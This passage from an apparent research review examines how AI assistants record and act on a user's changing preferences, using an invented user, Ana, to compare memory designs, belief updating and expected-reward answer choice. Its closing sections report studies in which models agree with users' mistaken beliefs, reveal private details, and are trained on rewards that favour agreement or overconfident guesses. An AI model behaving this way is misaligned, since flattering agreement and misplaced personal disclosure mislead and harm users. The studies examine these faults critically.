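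The assistant could ask Ana whether her preference for short answers will last. Her answer would help, but she may not know. Li and colleagues cite research on projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. Participants in their study also predicted their own later ratings, so the dataset could be used to test for this bias.

### What a fixed description can't reproduce

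Companies and researchers use simulated people to try out surveys and products. A language model usually plays each person from a "persona", a written profile that stays the same in every situation. Harry and Feng's main result is a proof that, under two assumptions, such a simulation can't reproduce the part of a person's behaviour that is specific to that person in a given situation.

Harry and Feng isolate this part by allowing for what the person does on average and what everyone does on average in the situation. Suppose that Ana wants nine lines by day and three at night, while Ben, another invented user, wants seven at both times. Ana's average is 6, the average at night is 5 and the overall average is 6.5, so we would expect her to want 6 + 5 − 6.5 = 4.5 lines at night. She wants 3, which is 1.5 fewer. Some of that difference may be typical of people like her, such as other night workers.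 They write Δ (delta) for the rest.

They assume that neither the persona nor the situations in which we observe the person carry information about Δ beyond what the person's general type and demographic details already provide. A simulated answer depends on the persona, the situation and random noise. Under a further technical condition on how the persona and the situation relate, these together carry no information about Δ. The answer therefore can't correlate with Δ, however large the model is or however long the persona is.

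The conclusion is close to the assumptions. Missing information rules out an accurate simulation, but a fixed text can contain that information. If a persona included the sentence "wants nine lines by day and three at night", a model could follow it and simulate Ana accurately in both situations. Harry and Feng accept that their proof does not cover a persona based on someone's own responses across situations. An assistant's notes often come from such responses, since Ana writes both by day and at night. The result therefore applies much better to a list of age, country and interests than to a good persona state.

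Harry and Feng also consider what happens if the assumptions hold only approximately. If M is the largest possible size of the quantities they compare, and L is the total information about Δ that leaks through the persona and the situation, their covariance is at most 4M²√(L/2). Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, and here it can never exceed M², so the bound is uninformative once L reaches one eighth of a nat, or about 0.18 bits. The result of a fair coin toss is one bit, and a few telling remarks in an interview could reveal 0.18 bits.

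Harry and Feng's empirical test is weak. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, simulate the 1,667 Reddit users and measured how well its answers tracked Δ. The average correlation was 0.026 with a fixed persona, 0.025 when the prompt also named the forum, and 0.004 with their own alternative, which selects a different identity for each situation. They calculate that the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.04 or more, so it can't show which design is better. The real scores are also the noisy ones from the earlier study, so even a perfect simulation would not correlate strongly with them.

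With fixed personas, 91% of the variation in simulated personality was between people, compared with 29% for the alternative, a difference large enough to matter. The 1% for real users is a poor standard, for the reasons above, but 91% is far too high even compared with Fleeson's 20 to 40%. A language model that plays a user from a fixed profile is likely to be much more constant than a real person.

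### Fixed tastes in changing circumstances

Some economists would say that Ana's tastes have not changed. Stigler and Becker (1977) argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that tastes are stable over time and much the same for everyone, and that economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in circumstances, including accumulated experience. On this view, someone who enjoys jazz more each year has the same tastes as before but has learned to hear more in the music.

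Ana may likewise have one fixed preference, for brief answers when tired and detailed ones when rested. In that case, only her sleep has changed since January. The user-conditioned reward R(x, r; u_t) already has this form, because R is a fixed function that takes u_t as an input.

This redescription removes the apparent contradiction between her two remarks and lets the assistant keep a note that may stay true for years. It also lets the assistant predict that she will want detail again when she is rested, and avoid treating every passing wish as a new taste. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who doesn't want an assistant to serve breakfast because she has just eaten. They doubt that this should count as a change in her reward function, and they find it strange to speak of such a change when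 only a person's beliefs have changed.

But any sequence of preferences can be redescribed as a single standing preference if we may add circumstances without limit, so the redescription is less informative than it seems. If Ana still wants short answers after a restful holiday, a defender of fixed tastes can say that her standing preference was for detail before she had worked nights and brevity afterwards. "Brief since the spring" only restates a lasting change, whereas "brief when tired" is useful to an assistant because tiredness comes and goes and leaves some evidence, such as the time of a message.

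A single fixed function also doesn't determine which of Ana's evaluations should count. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues consider including the user's state among the inputs of one reward function. We could then score each answer by the state she is in when she receives it, but that is a substantive choice that the function doesn't force us to make. People also have preferences about what should happen when they are in a different state.

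Suppose Ana asks her mortgage question at three in the morning. If she is tired, she would give the short answer 8 out of 10 and the long one 2. If she were rested, with the same question at the same hour, she would give the short answer 3 and the long one 9, because she doesn't want to choose a loan based on six lines. The same function R can produce all four scores if it takes the user's state as an input. The note "brief when tired" records only what she wants while she is tired. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar conflict in Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has energy, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired.

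They also prove that any problem with changing rewards can be turned into one with a fixed reward, provided that someone first decides how to score a whole history. They treat everything that has happened so far as part of the current state and give the chosen score as a single reward at the end. For Ana, someone must choose between her tired and rested evaluations, or combine them, before the fixed reward can be written down.

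## How conversations are turned into a persona state

An assistant can act only on what its record keeps of Ana's wishes, whether it should follow those she has when tired or those she has when rested. Three of her remarks bear on how long the assistant's answers should be: in January she said she liked detail, in April she mentioned her night shifts, and in June she asked for a short version. The aggregator f turns such conversations into the persona state S_t. Developers have built f in very different ways, and what gets lost depends on the design.

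### From whole transcripts to profiles

The simplest aggregator returns the transcripts unchanged. It loses nothing, but the model has to interpret the transcripts for each new question. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo et al., 2026) measured how well models do this on PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark of synthetic users whose preferences sometimes change. Qwen3.5 picked the right answer from a list 44.6% of the time without any history and 56.9% of the time with the full history. When it had to write the answer itself, the history didn't help: a model grader gave it an average score of 0.256 without the history and 0.227 with it. Lu and colleagues suggest that the list of options, which Ana's questions don't have, reminds the model which preference to look for.

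*BED-LLM* (2025), a paper on how language models can gather information by asking questions, describes a related fault. When a model estimates a person's preferences from earlier answers in its input, its probabilities often conflict with those answers. So a complete transcript doesn't guarantee that the model will infer the right preferences.

Retrieval also keeps the transcripts, but for each new question it passes on only the passages that most resemble the question. Liu and colleagues, who defined the persona-consistency objective, count f as the identity here too, because nothing has yet interpreted the conversations. The search loses information. A question about home insurance may bring up the conversation about mortgages but miss those about the boiler and the night shifts, and a passage can closely resemble the question long after it has stopped being true. In Lu and colleagues'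 test, Qwen3.5 with retrieval was right 46.0% of the time, hardly better than with no memory.

Other systems extract notes. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely copied design with two phases. After each exchange, a language model reads the new messages, the ten before them and a running summary, and writes down candidate facts. For each candidate, the software finds the ten most similar notes in the record, and the model chooses one of four operations. ADD stores the candidate as a new note, UPDATE adds its details to an existing note, DELETE removes a note that it contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing. In June the candidate might be "prefers short answers", and the model might delete "likes detailed explanations" because the two conflict. The record would then no longer show that Ana had wanted detail, or on which subjects.

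An older design gives each user a form with named fields. In *AI Persona* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2024), the fields cover demographics, personality, habits and preferences, and a language model rewrites their values as conversations accumulate:

v_i(t) = f_θ(v_i(t−1), (x_t, y_t)).

Here v_i(t) is the value of field i after step t, x_t is what the user wrote, y_t is the reply, and f_θ is the model that rewrites the values. If Ana's form has a field for answer length, its value might go from "detailed" to "short" in June. Because the new value depends only on the old value and the latest exchange, a detail that the model leaves out can't return unless Ana repeats it. The form also has no place for "short at night, long by day" unless the model fits it into an existing field.

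Wang and colleagues compared rewriting the form after every session, every third session and every fifth session. Rewriting after every third session worked best, scoring 6.07 for similarity to the user's true profile, compared with 5.88 for every session and 5.23 for every fifth. The differences are small and the users were simulated, but it's plausible that a model that rewrites the form after every session mistakes too many passing remarks for lasting traits.

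A lossy profile can be more useful than the full history. In *StreamProfileBench* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), models updated profiles of more than 7,000 real users of Chinese social media from batches of posts, then predicted which interests would appear in each user's next batch. Models that carried the profile forward predicted better than models that started afresh or received a longer history. However, they kept old interests in the profile for too long, which is the opposite fault to Mem0's deletions.

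### A probability for each possible state

All of these records state what Ana said or what she is like. A record could instead give a probability for each actual state she might be in. If b_t(u_t) is the probability of state u_t after conversation C_t, Bayes' rule gives

b_t(u_t) ∝ p(C_t | u_t) Σ p(u_t | u_{t−1}) b_{t−1}(u_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over all her possible previous states. The sum allows for the chance that she has changed since the last conversation. The factor in front then favours the states in which she would be likely to say what she has just said. The sign ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1.

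Suppose Ana wants either detail or brevity, and after her remark in January the assistant assigns a 90% probability to detail. Suppose also that someone in her position has a 15% chance of switching, in either direction, between January and June. Before she writes anything in June, the probability of detail has fallen to 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78%. She then asks for the short version. If people who want brevity make that request four times as often as people who want detail, the probability falls to 47%. If she had made the earlier remark only the day before her request, with no time to switch, the probability would have fallen from 90% to 69%.

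If the assumptions about how people change and speak are right, these probabilities keep everything the conversations reveal about u_t. But somebody has to list the possible states in advance, and the list in this example leaves out "detail about boilers only". The list also grows very fast, since thirty yes-or-no preferences have about a billion combinations. And if the 15% turns out to be a bad guess, nobody can recalculate the 47% without the transcripts.

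Lu and colleagues use the formula only as a guide. Their system, HabitusMem, has a small language model write notes in four parts: a claim, the evidence for it, the situations it applies to, and its status. The status can be active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it. The system keeps the raw conversations and writes new notes for each question. On PersonaMem-v2, the Qwen3.5 assistant was right 53.7% of the time with these notes, compared with 47.0% with Mem0 and 48.4% with an ordinary summary. The full history was better than the notes for choosing an answer from a list, but the notes scored higher for written answers (0.326, compared with 0.227 for the history).

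### When a record loses nothing that matters

We can now say exactly when an aggregator is good enough. A persona state loses nothing that matters about the user's actual state if

p(u_t | S_t) = p(u_t | C_1, …, C_t)

for every possible u_t. In words, someone who had read only the record would give each possible state of Ana the same probability as someone who had read every conversation and reasoned correctly about them. The record may omit the make of her boiler, provided that it tells us nothing about her preferences. It may also leave the reader very unsure what she wants, if the conversations do.

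Statisticians call a record a sufficient statistic for the hidden state, here u_t, if it supports the same probabilities for that state as the full history. In *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to agents that keep rewriting their own notes during a long task. The agent sees only its notes, so they compare the probabilities the notes support with those the full history supports. They look for the notes that leave the least uncertainty about the hidden state on average. This average uncertainty is never lower than it would be with the full history, and it is equal only if the notes are a sufficient statistic.

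The condition means that an aggregator may write the same record for two histories only if both support the same probabilities. Suppose Ben said yesterday that he likes detailed explanations and asks for the short version tonight, while Ana's two remarks are five months apart. On the figures above, the probability of detail should be 69% for Ben and 47% for Ana. If both records read "Likes detailed explanations. Once asked for the short version," any probability based on the record alone is wrong for at least one of them. In this case, adding the dates to the records would be enough to fix the problem.

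A short text summary also tends to turn a probability into a statement. A model that is 53% confident that Ana wants brevity may write "prefers short answers", and the uncertainty is then missing when it next reads the record. If it treats the note as certain and makes no allowance for change, Bayes' rule will keep the probability at 1 whatever Ana says next. If the record had kept the 53%, one long and curious follow-up question from her could bring the probability below 50%.

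Some evidence suggests that recording uncertainty helps. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents in simulated household tasks and science experiments. Agents that kept probabilities for where unseen objects might be, along with definite facts from past observations, consistently did better than agents that kept only the facts. A missing object is simpler than a person's wishes, though, because the agent can check the object's location directly.

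Measuring uncertainty can also mislead. Liu, Hao and colleagues can't observe the hidden state, so they ask the model how far the task has progressed and what information it still needs. They measure how spread out the model's probabilities are as it answers. On a question-answering task, summaries that made the model more certain were associated with more correct final answers (the correlation had an absolute value of 0.68). But the unfounded note "prefers short answers" would also make a model more certain. Their training also rewards finishing the task correctly, which should limit this problem, but an assistant for Ana would rarely get such a clear signal.

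Losses accumulate each time a summary is rewritten. *ABBEL* (Lidayan and Bjorner, 2025) reports that agents working from repeatedly updated summaries do worse than agents with the full history, and that rewarding summaries for the information they contain narrows the gap. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles it could solve without notes. GPT-5.4 received the correct solutions and distilled lessons from them, rewriting its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. The repeated rewriting caused the drop, because GPT-5.4 still solved every puzzle when it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once.

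One fault they found was that the model dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. The same fault would turn "likes detailed explanations of repairs" into "likes detailed explanations". Their notes were about solving problems, not about users, so we can't assume the effect would be the same size for persona states.

It is less clear how much the missing details matter for answers to users. When Lu and colleagues trained their system without the parts for evidence, situation and status, accuracy fell by only 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the assistant model. Hiding the user's question from the model that writes the notes reduced accuracy far more. With the Qwen3.5 assistant, it fell from 53.7% to about 40%, which is lower than with no notes. Without the question, the model has to predict which details will be needed, and in this test its wrong predictions reduced accuracy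 more than removing the three parts did. The test may understate the value of dates and uncertainty, since an assistant can often choose correctly from a list without information about how confident it should be.

### Correcting a note and recording a change

An aggregator that keeps notes needs at least five operations.

| Operation | What Ana might say | What should happen to the record |
|---|---|---|
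| Add | "I've just got a dog." | it gains a new note |
| Refine | "I meant explanations of repairs." | the January note now covers only repairs |
| Replace | "From now on, keep it short." | a new note takes over for current answers |
| Expire | "Keep it short this week, I'm moving house." | an exception lapses after a week |
| Keep as history | "Why did you write so much in the spring?" | the old note remains, with its dates |

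Mem0's original four operations could add and refine notes, but they replaced a note by deleting it and could not let one expire. A variant stored facts as links between people, places and things, and it kept outdated links but marked them as invalid. In April 2026, Mem0 dropped updating and deleting. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), overwriting sometimes erased key information, and deleting sometimes removed facts that would have been relevant later. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, for example, the assistant needs both cities to understand "my old neighborhood".

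The new version of Mem0 only adds notes. Its score on LongMemEval, a test of memory over many conversations, rose from 67.8 to 94.4. Mem0 also changed its search method at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from keeping old notes. On BEAM, a test with much longer histories, it scored 88.3 for following preferences but only 35.7 for resolving contradictions. Keeping both of Ana's notes preserves the evidence, but something still has to determine which one is current.

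How to handle notes that disagree depends partly on why they disagree. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, call a change in belief a revision when new information arrives about a world that has stayed the same, and an update when the world has changed. They argue that the rules of the AGM theory, which describes revision, need drastic modification to fit updates.

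Aravanis (2021), in *Relevance in Belief Update*, works through their best-known example. A book or a magazine is on a table, but not both, and the room is too dark to see which. A robot is told to make sure the book is on the floor. Afterwards we know that the book is not on the table. If we treat this as a revision, we conclude that the magazine must be on the table, since one of them was. But moving a book to the floor can't put a magazine on a table. An update takes each possible earlier situation separately and changes it as little as possible. If the book was on the table, the table is now empty, and if the magazine was there, it still is, so we should accept both possibilities.

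An assistant could make the same mistake about Ana. Suppose a badly written note says that she wants long answers about only one of two subjects, repairs or money, without saying which. She then says that she doesn't want long answers about repairs. If her wishes haven't changed, the subject must be money, and two pages on mortgages would suit her. But suppose she has moved into a rented flat where the landlord handles repairs, and has lost any interest she had in them. Then she may have wanted long answers about repairs before and want them about neither subject now, so the assistant can't conclude anything about mortgages.

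In handling the June request, the distinction matters most for notes the assistant inferred from the January request, such as a note that Ana would enjoy a long report on pensions. If she never wanted long answers about money, the assistant should revise, and the pensions note was also wrong from the start. If the night shifts changed her preference, it should update and keep its conclusions about the months before the change. If she is only temporarily tired, it should also update, but give the update an expiry date.

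The assistant can't tell from Ana's request which of these has happened. In *Generalized Update*, Boutilier (1995) argues that ordinary changes of belief mix revision and update, and he proposes choosing between explanations that each consist of an earlier situation, an event and its outcome. He scores each part by how surprising it would be, with 0 for something entirely expected, and chooses the explanation with the lowest total.

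Leaving tiredness aside, suppose it would be mildly surprising, scored as 1, if Ana had always wanted short answers about money. No further event is needed to explain her request, so the total is 1. The rival explanation is that she used to like detail about everything, which scores 0, and that the night shifts changed her taste. We know that the shifts started, but such a lasting effect would be more surprising, say 2, which makes the total 2. The first explanation has the lower total, so the assistant should revise. If she had thanked it warmly in March for a long answer about tax, the first explanation would be much more surprising, perhaps 3, and the assistant should update instead. The method is only as reliable as these numbers, but it shows what evidence would change the assistant's conclusion.

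### Notes that depend on other notes

Changing one note can undermine others. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, propose a method for finding the affected notes. The method stores notes as points in a graph with two kinds of link. A "supports" link runs from a note to a claim that rests on it, and a "used-by" link runs from a claim to a decision or recommendation that relied on it.

Suppose Ana's record contains the note "works days", which supports a second note, "is free in the evenings". The assistant used the second note when it recommended a 7 p.m. call with a mortgage adviser. In April she says she has started night shifts. A language model compares this news with each existing note and assigns one of six relations. The news may duplicate the note, refine it, update it, contradict it, be compatible with it because they concern different times, or be unrelated to it. Fixed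 rules then check the model's choice. Only an update or a contradiction changes a note directly, and here the news updates "works days".

The effect then spreads along the links. Anything the changed note supports now needs verification, and anything that used its claim becomes historical. If several paths reach the same note, it takes whichever state is furthest from active. Wang and colleagues never delete a note's text, but the note's state raises or lowers its rank in later searches.

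| State | Ana's note | Adjustment when she asks about the present |
|---|---|---|
| Active | "brother works days" | +0.12 |
| Needs verification | "is free in the evenings" | +0.04 |
| Historical only | "recommended a 7 p.m. call" | −0.10 |
| Superseded | "works days" | −0.22 |

The note about her brother stays active even though it closely resembles "works days", because the two are not linked. For a question about the past, the method favours historical and superseded notes instead. Before answering, it checks whether the question relies on an outdated fact. If Ana asks, "Since I work days, when should I ring the bank?", the model receives both the old and the current fact along with her question.

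Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 invented cases, each with six notes, one piece of news and three questions. The method answered 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best of five rival methods. The whole difference came from questions that relied on an outdated assumption, where the scores were 97% and 71%. A rival that rewrote notes in place correctly answered only 42% of the questions about the past, which supports Mem0's decision to stop overwriting.

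The gain seems to come mostly from checking the question's assumptions, since accuracy fell to 83% without that check. When the method didn't spread changes along links, it made 11 errors in 300 answers instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Wang and colleagues point out that each search returned up to five entries from a record with only six older notes and the news, so the search usually gave the model the relevant facts whatever their labels. Spreading may matter more in a record with thousands of notes, but they haven't tested that. The method also made 400 extra calls to a language model over the whole test, compared with 100 for the best rival.

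The largest gap is that people supplied the links. Every case had the same chain of three notes, and both later notes were affected, so the test couldn't show whether the method spreads changes too far. In use, an assistant would have to work out the links from Ana's conversations. "Works days" fairly obviously supports "is free in the evenings". It supports "likes detailed explanations" only if she liked detail because she had her evenings free, and she has never told the assistant why she likes it. If PACMI had that link, it would mark the January note for verification when she starts working nights, which would give the assistant a reason to ask her. Otherwise, it would leave the note active.

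## Scoring an answer by what the user now values

We could score each answer to Ana's mortgage question by what it is worth to her as she is now. Even a record with the right dates and links doesn't determine which answer is better, and neither do the probabilities that a model gives to the answers.

### A reward that depends on the user's state

The user-conditioned reward R(x, r; u_t) is such a score. In HorizonBench, Li and colleagues write the user's state in conversation t as a list with one current value for each of K preference dimensions:

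u_t = (v_{t,1}, …, v_{t,K}).

Ana's list might include preferences for detailed answers about repairs and brief answers about money. A six-line answer about mortgages would then earn a higher reward than a two-page one, whatever her record contains.

The formula needs the context x because people want different things from different conversations. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on adapting answers to individual users, gives cases where the same user prefers detail on one topic and brevity on another. A reward without x could not represent both preferences.

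A model can't observe u_t, so it has to compute its own score, s(r | H_t, x), from the context and the history H_t = (C_1, …, C_t). Li and colleagues count the model as correct if s and R rank the same candidate answer highest. If s still relies on Ana's January remark after her wishes have changed, the two rankings can differ, and the difference is the model's error.

The new definition meets some of the requirements that the old one failed.

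| What a definition has to specify | Does the user-conditioned reward specify it? |
|---|---|
| An actual state separate from the record, with errors counted against the actual state | Yes |
| A score that ignores the judged model's probabilities and rates how well the answer serves the user | Partly: it ignores them, but it measures fit with preferences, which may differ from benefit |
| When a later remark replaces, limits or leaves alone an earlier preference | Partly: each dimension has one current value, but there is no rule for inferring it from remarks |
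| Which facts may change, and what the system may see | Yes for preferences: they carry a time index, and the model sees only the conversations |
| What the aggregator must preserve | No: s takes the whole history |
| What counts as evidence when the history fits several states, and whether asking is acceptable | No |

### Choosing an answer without knowing the state

An assistant has to answer Ana while it is still unsure what she wants. If it keeps a probability b_t(u) for each of her possible states, the usual rule in decision theory is to weight the reward in each state by its probability, and to choose the response r that maximises

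Σ_u b_t(u) R(x, r; u).

Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to Ana wanting detail about mortgages and 0.4 to her wanting brevity. A long answer scores 1 if she wants detail and 0 if she wants brevity, because she won't read it. A short answer scores 1 if she wants brevity and 0.4 if she wants detail, because it still lists the figures to compare. The assistant could also ask her which she prefers. In that case, we can subtract 0.1 for the interruption and assume that she then gets the answer she wants.

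| Response | She wants detail (0.6) | She wants brevity (0.4) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Short answer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

An assistant that treats the note "prefers detail" as certain compares a reward of 1 for the long answer with 0.4 for the short one, and writes the long answer. But the short answer has the higher expected reward, even though the user is more likely to want detail, because giving a long answer to someone who wants brevity is a worse mistake than giving a short answer to someone who wants detail.

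The short answer wins by a small margin. If p is the probability that she wants detail, the long answer is worth p and the short one 1 − 0.6p, so the short answer wins only when p is below 0.625. It would also lose if it were worth 0.3 instead of 0.4 to someone who wants detail. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing how much better one answer is than another, whereas the test in HorizonBench requires knowing only which is best.

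The case for asking depends much less on the exact numbers. With these rewards, asking is best whenever p is between about 0.17 and 0.9. Even if Ana misjudges her own wishes one time in five, asking first is worth about 0.75. Asking would be worth less if the assistant did it before every answer. A response can also be the best choice without being ideal in any state. A six-line answer followed by an offer of the full explanation might be worth 0.8 to her in both states, making it a better choice than either plain answer, and it doesn't make her wait.

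Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*, trained an assistant to search the user's profile for preferences relevant to the request and to ask the user if it finds none. On dialogues whose profiles lacked the necessary information, its accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 54.2% for the best rival method. But it doesn't ask when the profile contains a relevant but doubtful note, so it would probably find Ana's January remark and give her the two pages without asking.

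### Training with simulated users

To train a model on a user-conditioned reward, developers need users whose states they know. *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated users. Its method, RLPA, is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for the responses it tries out.

GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a written profile and has instructions to reveal it gradually. At each turn, the model in training writes a response and also its current guess at the profile. Both profiles are lists of slots with values, such as "answer length: brief". The profile reward is

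2 × (matching slots) / (slots guessed + slots in the true profile).

If the true profile has four slots and the model guesses three, two of them correctly, the reward is 4/7, or 0.57. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini gives the response reward. It judges how well the response fits the profile and checks whether it is natural, relevant, logically consistent, engaging and informative. If the response fails any of these five checks, the response reward is 0. Training maximises the sum of both rewards over the conversation.

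Zhao and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and raised its alignment score from 8.0 to 73.4 out of 100 on ALOE, a benchmark of conversations with simulated users. Two standard training methods brought the same model to about 45. When the test profiles contained unfamiliar kinds of attributes, it scored 52.7. Zhao and colleagues write that their model ranked first in both tests, but their results table shows higher scores, 74.6 and 54.7, for GPT-4o when it was instructed to criticise and revise its own answers. Coming this close is still impressive for a model of that size. Most of the gain came from the response reward, which gave 66.2 when used alone, compared with 45.5 for the profile reward alone.

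In another test, the researchers changed the user's profile at the sixth turn. The RLPA model scored 70.3 at that turn and 82.4 by the ninth, whereas a model trained with one of the standard methods fell from 71.6 to 25.7. The RLPA model could therefore revise its initial estimate of the user's profile, even though it was trained on fixed profiles. However, the simulated user revealed the new profile turn by turn, which is much stronger evidence than one remark about night shifts.

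The response reward compares the answer with the profile that the model has inferred, not with the simulated user's true profile, so it is closer to R(x, r; S_t) than to R(x, r; u_t). Suppose Ana's true profile has four slots, and the model infers three correctly but infers that she prefers brevity when she prefers detail. Its profile reward is 0.75 whatever answer it writes. If it writes six lines, it can also earn the full response reward, for a total of 1.75. If it writes the two pages she wants, it may earn nothing more. When the model makes this mistake, training therefore favours the answer she doesn't want. The profile reward should make such mistakes rarer, but the researchers wrote the true profile themselves, so they could have scored responses against it directly.

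The profile reward also encourages guessing. Adding a slot raises the expected reward whenever the chance of getting it right is more than half the current reward. At a reward of 0.57, any guess with more than a 29% chance of being right raises the expected reward. Early in a conversation, when the reward may be only 0.1, the chance needs to be only more than 5%. A model trained on this reward has an incentive to record preferences like "prefers short answers" on very little evidence. A reward for accurate probabilities would remove that incentive and provide the b_t(u) that the expected reward requires.

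### Several states behind one history

A real user's history can fit several states. Let A be the possibility that Ana has wanted detail all along, and B the possibility that she has wanted brevity since April. Bayes' rule gives

p(A | H_t) / p(B | H_t) = [p(H_t | A) / p(H_t | B)] × [p(A) / p(B)].

The first ratio on the right compares how likely she was to write these messages under each possibility. If she was equally likely to write them either way, that ratio is 1, and reading her conversations doesn't change the odds. A more capable model or a longer search through the transcripts wouldn't help. The figure of 0.6 would then come entirely from assumptions about people in general, such as how often night work changes what they want to read. Two assistants could make different assumptions and choose different answers, and the transcripts wouldn't show which was right.

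This is the identification problem, and its severity depends on how clearly events indicate new preferences. Li and colleagues tested this on 60 of their questions. They gave three annotators the earlier preference, what the user wrote in the conversation about the life event, and five possible values for the preference now. A majority chose the intended value, which the benchmark counts as correct, for 86.7% of the questions, and all three did so for 70%. Agreement was good, but a language model had invented each event and its new preference together, so they probably match better than they do in real life. The annotators also didn't have to find the relevant conversation. Even so, most of them didn't choose the intended value for eight questions.

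New evidence helps only if the user's likely behaviour depends on what they want. Suppose the assistant sends Ana six lines with a link to a fuller explanation, and she would open the link 80% of the time if she wants detail and 20% of the time if she wants brevity. Opening it would raise the probability that she wants detail from 60% to 86%, and ignoring it would lower it to 27%. An assistant can therefore learn what users want from how they respond to its answers, as well as by asking them.

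The sizes of the rewards are also hard to identify. Developers usually estimate rewards from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, point out that adding a constant to every reward for one prompt does not affect this kind of training, so rewards for different prompts may not share a scale. Adding a constant to the rewards in one of Ana's states would not change the ranking, because it would raise the expected reward of every answer equally. But halving all rewards in the brevity state would lower the short answer's expected reward to 0.44, and the long answer would score higher. Ana's choices in each state show which answer she prefers there, but they are weaker evidence of how much a bad answer in one state matters compared with a bad answer in the other.

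### When a better fit makes a worse answer

Even an assistant that knew u_t exactly could answer badly by tailoring its answer too heavily to it. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of models answering simple finance questions with details from users' profiles that the questions didn't call for. One model introduced an explanation of GDP with "Given your background as a retired police officer". Another answer to a request for a definition mentioned the user's inheritance, a grandparent's death and signs of stress. Some models answered correctly and then added unrequested advice about mental health or careers.

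*PersonaMem-v3* describes an "over-personalization tax", in which a model that gets better at using personal information may also use it where it shouldn't. One example is a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's interest in cosmetic surgery. The benchmark scores restraint from 0 to 100 on three tasks in which the assistant should hold back. GPT-5.5 scored 75.4 when it read the user's full history and 71.0 when it read its own notes on that history. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher with notes (69.9) than with the full history (57.0). On questions where the assistant should avoid mentioning a sensitive event, Gemini revealed private information in 36.6% of cases with the full history and 6.5% with notes.

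Memory increased restraint in Gemini and reduced it in GPT-5.5. When each model used the other's notes, both showed more restraint with the notes written by GPT-5.5, although the paper's text and chart give different figures for the size of the effect. Gemini's improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from writing unusually discreet notes. It may treat a summary as background and raw events as something to mention. Every system in the comparison had the user's history in some form, so the scores compare ways of supplying it and don't measure how much restraint a model loses by having personal information at all.

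Fitting the user can also mean agreeing with them when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Users are often right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, where the model accepts a claim it should have corrected or qualified. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit such agreement with a particular simulated user, and tested 14 models on them with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user.

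The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of a different person made little difference, so the increase came from the profile's match with the user, not from the extra text. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. Because the messages were written to provoke agreement, the experiment shows that profiles can cause this fault but does not measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

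In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used conversations that 38 people had with a chatbot over two weeks. They asked models for advice on personal conflicts and checked whether the answers found any fault with the person asking. Adding a memory profile of the participant increased uncritical answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

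The aggregator can make sycophancy much worse. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked the model about the same subject. For questions the model had answered correctly without context, they measured how often it switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7% of cases when it had the full conversation. When it had notes from memory systems instead, it switched in 18.1% (Zep), 34.3% (MemOS) and 41.2% (Mem0). On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

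Their explanation is that the notes keep the user's belief but lose the assistant's correction. Suppose Ana wrote in March that fixed-rate mortgages are always cheaper, and the assistant explained why they aren't. A note that reads "believes fixed rates are always cheaper" is accurate, but the model that reads it in May doesn't see the explanation. The results fit this account. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was about the same whether the assistant in the original conversation had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). When the user accepted the criticism, the rate fell to 6.9%. When the user had been right from the start, models that would have answered the moral questions wrongly usually answered them correctly with the notes, so the notes strongly influence the answer whether or not the belief is true.

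Training can add to the problem if the reward favours agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write scoring instructions for qualities such as supportiveness. Its instructions for "social harmony" favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 qualities likely to encourage inappropriate agreement and trained a small model on each. Such agreement was about 3 points higher than after training on the opposite quality. Training on randomly chosen qualities raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. RLPA's response reward may have a similar weakness, since factual accuracy isn't among its five checks.

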